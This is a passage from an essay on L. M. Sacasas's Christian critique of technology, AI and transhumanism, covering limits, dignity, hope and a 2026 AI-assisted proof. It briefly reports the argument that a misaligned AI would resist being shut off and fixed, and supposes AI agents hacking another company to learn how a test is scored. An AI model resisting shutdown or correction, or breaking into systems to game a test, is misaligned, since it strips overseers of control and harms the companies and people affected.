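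This is persuasive about the students who were already going through the motions, but a technology can also worsen a weakness it exposes. At the same event, Sacasas described the moment when a student struggling with a difficult text discovers that he or she can think. A student who gets a summary from a chatbot may never have that struggle. Sacasas can accept this, since he believes tools change their users and he limits the word "apocalyptic" to what AI reveals, but it means that revelation is only part of AI's effect.

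His explanation of the fear is more doubtful. Brennan gives the usual reason for worrying about advanced AI. Operators can turn off and fix an ordinary program that malfunctions, but an AI with the wrong goals would have an incentive to prevent that, and might be able to. This reasoning doesn't depend on any view of what a person is, so people who think of themselves as thoroughly embodied could find it just as alarming.

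Sacasas has better evidence about AI researchers who keep working on something they think might bring calamity. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who often asked them why they continued. Many felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world, which does sound like a religious calling. Sacasas pairs this with Robert Oppenheimer's testimony that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Oppenheimer's explanation fits a religious reading less well than the pairing suggests, because it requires only curiosity, one of the ordinary motives that Noble's critics had already proposed.

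### A faith in decline

In The Convivial Society's *Secularization Comes for the Religion of Technology* (2024), Sacasas turns to secularization in its usual sense, the decline of a religion, and applies it to faith in technology. He thinks the loss of this faith is more consequential than the retreat of religion from modern life that sociologists described in the 1960s, but has gone almost unnoticed because few people recognized faith in technology as a religion.

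He calls this thesis "lightly provocative" and offers it as a way to understand a general sense of cultural stagnation, the manifestos of techno-optimists, and the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days. He also offers it as a way to understand the movements of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and effective accelerationists, who want technology, AI above all, to advance as fast as it can.

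Andreessen's manifesto can be read as a sign of declining faith in technology, because people seldom write out a creed that everyone around them takes for granted. By The Economist's count, it uses the phrase "we believe" 113 times. Andreessen also complains of a decades-long campaign of demoralization against technology, so he evidently thinks the faith needs defending. Replying to a comment from a reader of The Convivial Society, Sacasas said he had nearly included EPCOT in the essay because the Disney park, which began as a plan for an experimental city of tomorrow, was abandoning its original vision. Another reader took him to be comparing the present with the Reformation, when a single church splintered. In that comparison, altruists and accelerationists would be rival sects of one weakening faith.

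There is some evidence that the public has lost confidence in technology. In a 2023 review, Sacasas wrote of an "age of tech backlash". Around 2010 people expected digital technologies to bring a golden age of democracy, but the 2016 American election did much to turn opinion against them. The other speakers on the 2026 panel described graduating students booing at the mention of AI.

Others think this faith is growing. Epstein, in *Tech Agnostic*, compares the rise of the tech industry with the conversion of the emperor Constantine, which put Christianity on course to dominate the West. VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* cites media reports that a growing number of people believe they are receiving spiritual messages through AI. Both sides could be right if the general public is losing faith while a smaller group believes more fervently. That group includes people who run and finance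 AI companies, so the faith could still have more power with fewer believers.

The thesis is also too easy to confirm. Sacasas can read silence about faith in technology as a sign that everyone takes it for granted, and loud professions of it as a sign that it is in trouble. The form of a creed proves little in any case. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) likens Andreessen's "we believe" to the American yard signs declaring that science is real. Repeating the same questions about technology in public surveys over several decades would test the thesis better than reading manifestos.

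On the May 2026 panel, Sacasas talked about "manufactured inevitability". The moderator, Adam Kronk, had described pausing to think while writing in Google Docs, and the program offering to write with its AI. Sacasas replied that it didn't have to be that way, and that companies create the impression that AI was bound to come by putting it everywhere. He cited Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot in the 1960s and called the myth of inevitability a tranquilizer of the conscience. If a technology was going to come anyway, those who profit from it can disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

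In 2015 Sacasas traced the sense of inevitability to a belief in progress that replaced providence. In 2026 he traced it to decisions about products. Outsiders can check those decisions without settling any question about the Middle Ages. J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, two scholars of religion, use both explanations in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*. They see AI as the latest chapter in Noble's religion of technology and call technological determinism a marketing tool.

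Some of the pressure is real, however. The photographer Jeremy Cowart told the same panel that he was losing work because agencies and brands now use AI, and that creative people would have to find a way to embrace it. His clients can switch to something cheaper whether or not he believes the technology is inevitable.

### Origins, truth and danger

If transhumanist hopes did come from Christianity, that would not make them false. Sacasas could hardly argue otherwise, since he shares the original hopes. His objection has to be that the transhumanist versions have lost their basis. Christians expect the resurrection because they trust God to bring it about, and people who leave God out need some other reason to expect anything similar. Transhumanists offer reasons from biology and computing, so whether anyone can slow ageing or copy a mind is a question for experiment. Sacasas does not argue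 that uploading is impossible.

The history of an idea can't show that AI is safe, either. In 2023 Sacasas wrote that we must not understand the threat "ultimately" as the arrival of an alien superintelligence. The Patheos blogger religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, similarly worries less about a rebellion by sentient machines than about people who treat "the work of their hands as divine". But a system doesn't have to be sentient or worshipped to do damage. Suppose that AI agents taking a security test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. That would be equally worrying whatever the engineers' religious beliefs.

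Brennan's essay raises a different difficulty, though it responds to the philosopher Émile Torres, not Sacasas. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related movements, which Torres calls a secular religion in which people build heaven for themselves. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". Brennan also objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

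This second complaint counts against Sacasas's 2024 essay, which places effective altruists inside the religion of technology. Some of them give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets, and we can explain why they want to save children from malaria without a theory of lost transcendence. The complaint is weaker against his case about uploading. There he relies on people's hope of escaping death and the body, and wanting a better world doesn't commit anyone to that hope.

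Torres's own life is evidence that transhumanism can take the place of Christianity. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres left evangelical Christianity, embraced transhumanism and has acknowledged that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is one person's testimony, but it is more direct evidence than any resemblance between the two sets of doctrines.

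Two parts of Sacasas's case don't depend on Noble's history or on Christian belief. One is his point about moral brokenness. Making people cleverer or longer-lived doesn't make them kinder, and they may do more harm. The other comes from a 1972 exchange that he reprints in *Apocalyptic AI*. The philosopher Hans Jonas said that modern enterprises have a built-in tendency towards utopia and push us towards final situations. He added that neither he nor Hannah Arendt possessed any ultimate truths, whether by knowledge, conviction or faith. He concluded that people who don't know what is ultimately desirable for human beings should at least avoid bringing such situations about, and Arendt agreed.

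## Human limits, dignity and hope

Jonas and Arendt recommended caution because neither claimed to know what is ultimately good for human beings. Sacasas, as a Christian, thinks he knows something about this good, and his account begins with the body. He told Davis that "the body is good and its limitations are good", and called this one of the theological pillars of his thinking about technology.

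### From the good body to good limits

Sacasas argues that the body is good, drawing on the Christian doctrines of creation, the incarnation and the resurrection. In Genesis, God makes human beings with bodies and declares them good. Christians believe that God later took on a human body in Jesus, one that got hungry and tired and could die, and that he will raise the dead in bodies too. If this is true, having a body is not a misfortune, and Sacasas concludes that people should not try to escape or re-engineer it.

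These doctrines give less support to the claim that the body's limits are good. A good thing can have faults worth fixing. Christians expect the resurrected body never to decay, so they expect God to remove at least one limit. They also believe that the fall damaged the world, so some of what people now suffer was never part of the gift. Sacasas needs a further argument that limits help people live well, and he takes it from Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and essayist.

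Berry points out in "Faustian Economics" that a small plot of land can keep yielding indefinitely if somebody looks after it. Sacasas contrasts this with consumer culture, which he thinks teaches people that they can buy a good life. He and Davis also discussed obligations to other people. Someone who stays in a town to care for ageing parents gives up life in an exciting city, but may be more fulfilled for having stayed. Davis, a Latter-day Saint, added that members of his church attend the congregation for their area instead of choosing one, so they have to learn to love people they would not have picked.

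The congregation is the best of these examples because its benefit depends on the limit. Members who could choose among churches would lose the practice in loving awkward neighbours. Berry's plot is a good argument for being content with a modest farm or income, but not much of one for being content with the limits that transhumanists care about, such as ageing. Well-kept land renews itself, but a human body wears out however well we treat it.

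Sacasas turns to one of Berry's Sabbath poems, which says that we live "the given life and not the planned". He contrasts this idea of givenness with Harari's account of death as an engineering problem. People in every culture have thought about death to understand what a human life is, and an engineer who sees death only as a fault to repair leaves out that thinking. People who receive life as a gift respond with gratitude and care, and try to learn from the world as well as to change it.

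But the two attitudes can coexist. An oncologist may spend the day treating death as a technical problem and the evening sitting with a dying patient. Sacasas allows for this when he says gratitude doesn't stop anyone from acting on the world. He criticizes people who have only the engineer's attitude.

### Which limits should medicine leave alone?

Sacasas gives no rule for deciding which human limits to overcome. He told Davis that limits "don't necessarily exist to be transcended", and "necessarily" allows for exceptions such as antibiotics. He has to allow for them, since nobody thinks the child mortality of earlier centuries helped anyone to flourish.

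The common answer that medicine may heal but should not enhance is hard to maintain. A vaccine gives people an immunity they did not have by nature. Ageing is natural, so a drug that slowed it would count as an enhancement even if it only prevented heart attacks and dementia.

Sacasas's advice to parents suggests a better answer. He tells them to start with the virtues they want to encourage in their children, rather than with limits on technology, and then to restrict whatever gets in the way. We can treat bodily limits similarly, by asking what good depends on each one and whether people would lose it along with the limit. Nobody lost anything of value when smallpox disappeared. A town where nobody needed anybody else would lose the mutual care that Sacasas and Illich prize. Ageing falls in between, since frailty draws care from younger relatives, but ten more healthy years would still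 leave plenty of occasions for care. By this test Sacasas has no reason to oppose much of the research on ageing, though he could still object to people who expect it to save them.

### Becoming like God

Some Christians think that God wants people to outgrow their present limits. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, Lincoln Cannon (2026) defines transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities. Cannon, who draws on Mormon teaching, is answering another writer's article in Comment and does not mention Sacasas. He traces transhumanism to theosis, or deification, the ancient teaching that human beings can and should become like God. He cites Paul, who tells believers that they can inherit God's glory with Christ, and Peter, who encourages them to share in the divine nature. Jesus also told his disciples that they would do greater works than his own.

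Cannon denies that transhumanists must want to escape from dependence or the body. He says that all minds have bodies, and he likens moving a mind into a more robust body to resurrection. Sacasas's charge that transhumanists would gladly leave the body behind therefore fits Minsky and Moravec much better than Cannon.

Cannon also argues that anyone who treats our current biological limits as permanent is proposing a radical change to human nature, because human nature has never been static. This is clever, but it doesn't apply to someone who merely declines to redesign people, since that person can still let human nature change on its own.

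Christians usually reply to Cannon that God deifies people by grace. *Technological Salvation?* quotes Nathan Mladin of the think tank Theos, who calls the transhuman body "a human project to be completed", whereas Christians await a resurrected body as a gift. But Berry's plot makes this distinction between gift and project hard to maintain, because the land is a gift that feeds only people who work it. Christians also thank God for medicines that chemists made. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* extends this reasoning to AI, calling it "a divine gift" for human work. It takes Christ, who enlarges humanity, as the true measure of human scale, whereas Illich measured it by what ordinary people can master.

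Human ingenuity is also part of the life people are given. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "Promethean humanism" in Silicon Valley, which honours people for striving and struggling. Its admirers could tell Sacasas that they are using a gift as its giver intended. He can hardly object to effort itself, so he would have to answer by looking at what they are striving for.

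Cannon and Sacasas still disagree about trust. Becoming like Christ means above all loving as he did, and no drug or implant will do that for anyone. Cannon sees the difficulty and thinks our growing power will probably destroy us unless we share it and cooperate. He asks for "a practical working trust" that compassion can grow along with capability. Sacasas doesn't think human beings can give grounds for that much trust.

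### Hope and surprise

Sacasas says that, theologically, "our hope is ultimately not in our own resources." Hope in his sense is trust in God, so a hopeful person can expect next year to be dreadful and still hope. An optimist, by contrast, expects things to go well and can usually give reasons, such as recent laboratory results. Sacasas thinks trust in God keeps Christians from looking to the next technical fix for salvation.

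Sacasas connects this to Illich's description of grace as an openness to surprise. When friends gathered, Illich used to light a candle for the stranger who might still arrive, and who might be Christ. A host who plans every detail of the evening leaves no room for such a guest.

Sacasas treats the wish to control the future as the opposite of hope. He suggests that Jesus's command to take no thought for tomorrow may be harder to obey now than his command to turn the other cheek, because companies sell us so many tools for managing the future. He told Davis that the more determined people are to have control, the more anxious they become. He offers no evidence for this, and it is doubtful as a general rule, since a family with savings and insurance usually worries less than a family with neither. His remark fits people who check a sleep score every morning better than people who pay into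 a pension.

The philosopher Martin Hägglund raises a deeper problem for anyone who praises limits and also hopes for eternal life. In *This Life*, which The Philosopher's *Time and Timelessness* discusses, he argues that people care about things only because they can lose them. Nothing can go wrong in heaven, he says, so nothing there could concern anybody, and no activity would have a point. If he is right, Christians hope to be freed from death, the limit that gives all the others their value.

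Sacasas can reply that the limits he values most would remain after the resurrection, since people would still have bodies and depend on God and on one another. Hägglund's premise also seems too strong, because someone can love a piece of music without fear of losing it. But if people could flourish without death, as this reply implies, Sacasas cannot defend death as a condition of flourishing. He has to base his case against the engineers on their attitude and on where they place their trust.

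### Attention and the shared table

Sacasas thinks people learn to receive the world as a gift by paying attention to it. His best-known essay on the subject is "If Your World Is Not Enchanted, You're Not Paying Attention". Writers often call the modern world disenchanted, by which they mean that it seems to have less meaning and magic than it did before industry and modern science. On the panel in Comment, Sacasas said that the world is as enchanted as ever but people have become less skilled at perceiving it. Mockingbird's *Only Ever Haunted* reports his view that disenchantment and inattention reinforce each other. Presumably people who expect little of the world look at it less closely, and so find less in it.

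Sacasas criticizes the habit of looking at things first for their use. He wants people to put a thing's uses aside long enough to see it, and he illustrates the point with Genesis. When God plants the garden, the trees are pleasing to the eye and good for food. When Eve considers the forbidden fruit, she sees first that it is good for food and then that it is pleasing to look at. The order of two phrases is weak evidence for a theory of perception, but it makes his meaning clear.

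An atheist can watch a warbler as closely as a Christian can and be just as moved. Attention may bring back wonder, but it can't show that someone gave us the warbler, which Sacasas says he believes "as a Christian by conviction".

Birds are also his example of a good use of AI. He told the panel that he keeps a smartphone only for the Merlin app, which identifies birds. Someone who can name a particular bird notices more than someone who hears only birdsong, and the app has trained him to listen. He calls it a crutch and hopes to set it aside so that he can teach his children to recognize birds without it.

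His example of a bad use is an app that sent automated notes to people's loved ones at random, so that users didn't have to remember to write. *Life Cannot Be Delegated* (Sacasas, 2024) had offered its title as a principle for thinking about technology, and it explains the difference between this app and Merlin well. Merlin supplies a name, but Sacasas still does the listening. The notes app takes over the remembering, which was the point of writing. A mother is glad of a message because it means that her son thought of her, and an automated note doesn't mean that.

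It matters more whether a tool takes over the part of an activity that makes the activity worth doing than whether the user can eventually do without the tool. Reading glasses are harmless, even though nobody outgrows them. A son may always need a calendar reminder of a birthday, but he still has to pick up the phone. Merlin could fail this test if a birdwatcher who only wanted a longer list collected the names and stopped listening. Sacasas depends on his own discipline to avoid this.

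When the moderator asked for practical advice, Sacasas recommended eating together. He borrowed a phrase from the New Testament about not forsaking "the gathering of ourselves together", and applied it to meals, reading and conversation as well as to worship. He said that dealing with other people is a skill, and that people who have everything delivered get worse at it. At his Study Center, students have met weekly for twelve weeks to read all of *Crime and Punishment*.

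Almost anyone can follow this advice, but an audience member asked what could be done about the profit-seeking and geopolitical rivalry behind AI. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher and fellow panelist, replied that AI companies depend on people's willingness to pay for their products, so users have the power to break them. People who eat together might organize a boycott, but they might not.

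### Dignity after the Riemann hypothesis

Sullivan told the same audience that chatbots had refuted a theory of human dignity. She asks her first-year students what makes human beings special. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, she would have accepted the answer that only we can solve mathematical problems and make art and poetry, and that our dignity depends on these abilities. She now calls that answer "empirically false". She would instead base dignity on our bodies, our capacity to give and receive love, our free will, and our ability to grasp the true, the good and the beautiful.

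The moderator, Adam Kronk, thought Sacasas looked unconvinced, but Sacasas said he had only paused and wanted to think about it. He granted that a chatbot generates words but called the result a simulation, because "there is no self there". A parrot produces words too, he said, and no parrot had ever made him question himself. He said a chatbot can also produce words of love, but that this differs from what happens when he texts his mother that he loves her. He admitted he doesn't fully understand how these systems work, and he didn't pursue the point.

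Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

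The proof exposes a weakness in Sacasas's reply. A declaration of love is worth something only if a self behind the words means it, but a proof that passes every check is valid whatever produced it, even if it is called "simulated." Sullivan was right that mathematical ability no longer sets human beings apart.

But she was too quick to say that this refutes the theory of dignity. Someone who thinks dignity rests on intellect could keep the theory and grant dignity to the machine. An older and better objection is that newborn babies can't do mathematics, yet they have as much dignity as anyone. Sullivan's alternative theory has a problem too, because she says that AI cannot grasp truth, and a critic can now point to the Riemann hypothesis. She would have to answer that producing a proof is different from understanding it, which is close to the distinction Sacasas was trying to make.

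A few days after the panel, Sacasas advised readers in *Do Not Resign From Life* not to stake their dignity on being unique. The proof does not affect this position. He wrote that we have built machines that fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, and that the kite has no reason to stop flying. Even if machines can think, which he granted for the sake of argument, he said people should keep thinking because it makes them happy and because it is "still your thing to do".

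This holds up better than anything either of them said on the panel, but it leaves some people out. The kite comparison doesn't account for the wish to be first. Part of a research mathematician's joy is in finding what nobody knew before, and a machine that finds it sooner takes that part away. Sacasas reports a growing sadness among professors and students who wonder what their skills are for. Others need their skills to earn a living. He also sets aside the harm that people can do with machines as "a different problem".

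Sacasas has also moved from dignity to joy, which is a different subject. Dignity concerns how others must treat a person, while joy gives that person a reason to do something. Describing a recent article of his, he locates our humanity in "our distinct capacity to receive the gift of existence". This returns to the idea of givenness and offers a basis for dignity that machines can't undermine by outperforming us. It doesn't depend on ability, since babies receive existence as fully as mathematicians do. But by calling the capacity "distinct", he claims that humans are unique, and he had just advised readers not to rely on uniqueness. He concedes in a footnote that nobody can say what makes people happy without some account of what people are.

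Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* the week of the panel. According to Sullivan, the pope rejects a "technocratic logic" that treats the human condition as a set of defects, and finds human greatness in frail creatures who can love and be loved. Sacasas would agree. The pope goes further into policy, with passages on workers' rights and job retraining. He says AI may imitate language, behaviour and analytical skill but lacks the relational and spiritual side of human life. According to an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the political writer Yuval Levin objects that this view is too narrow and dismissive to account for how much AI could change. Sacasas's remark about simulation is open to the same objection, because a system with no self can still replace a photographer.

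### Readers who do not share the faith

Much of this account does not depend on its theology. In *What Do Human Beings Need?*, Sacasas starts from the French philosopher Simone Weil, whom the Free French asked in 1943 to report on how France might recover after liberation, and from Borgmann's view that political reformers must consider "the substance of the good life". People of any religion or none can agree that they need company, useful skills and time to look at things. Hägglund values human finitude and sees no need for heaven.

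Givenness, the idea that life is a gift, is harder for an atheist to share because a gift implies a giver. She can still feel lucky to be alive and take good care of a world she didn't make. Someone born with a painful inherited disease may find the word "gift" cruel. Christians can say that the fall spoiled the gift, but an atheist has no such explanation and may prefer Martin Heidegger's "thrownness", the idea that we are thrown into a life we did not choose. Davis dislikes the violence of that image, but it could still be accurate.

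Sacasas cannot pass on his hope without the faith it depends on. He can be open to surprise because he trusts God, who he believes sends it. Someone without that trust could as easily expect the next surprise to be a tumour as a welcome stranger at the door.
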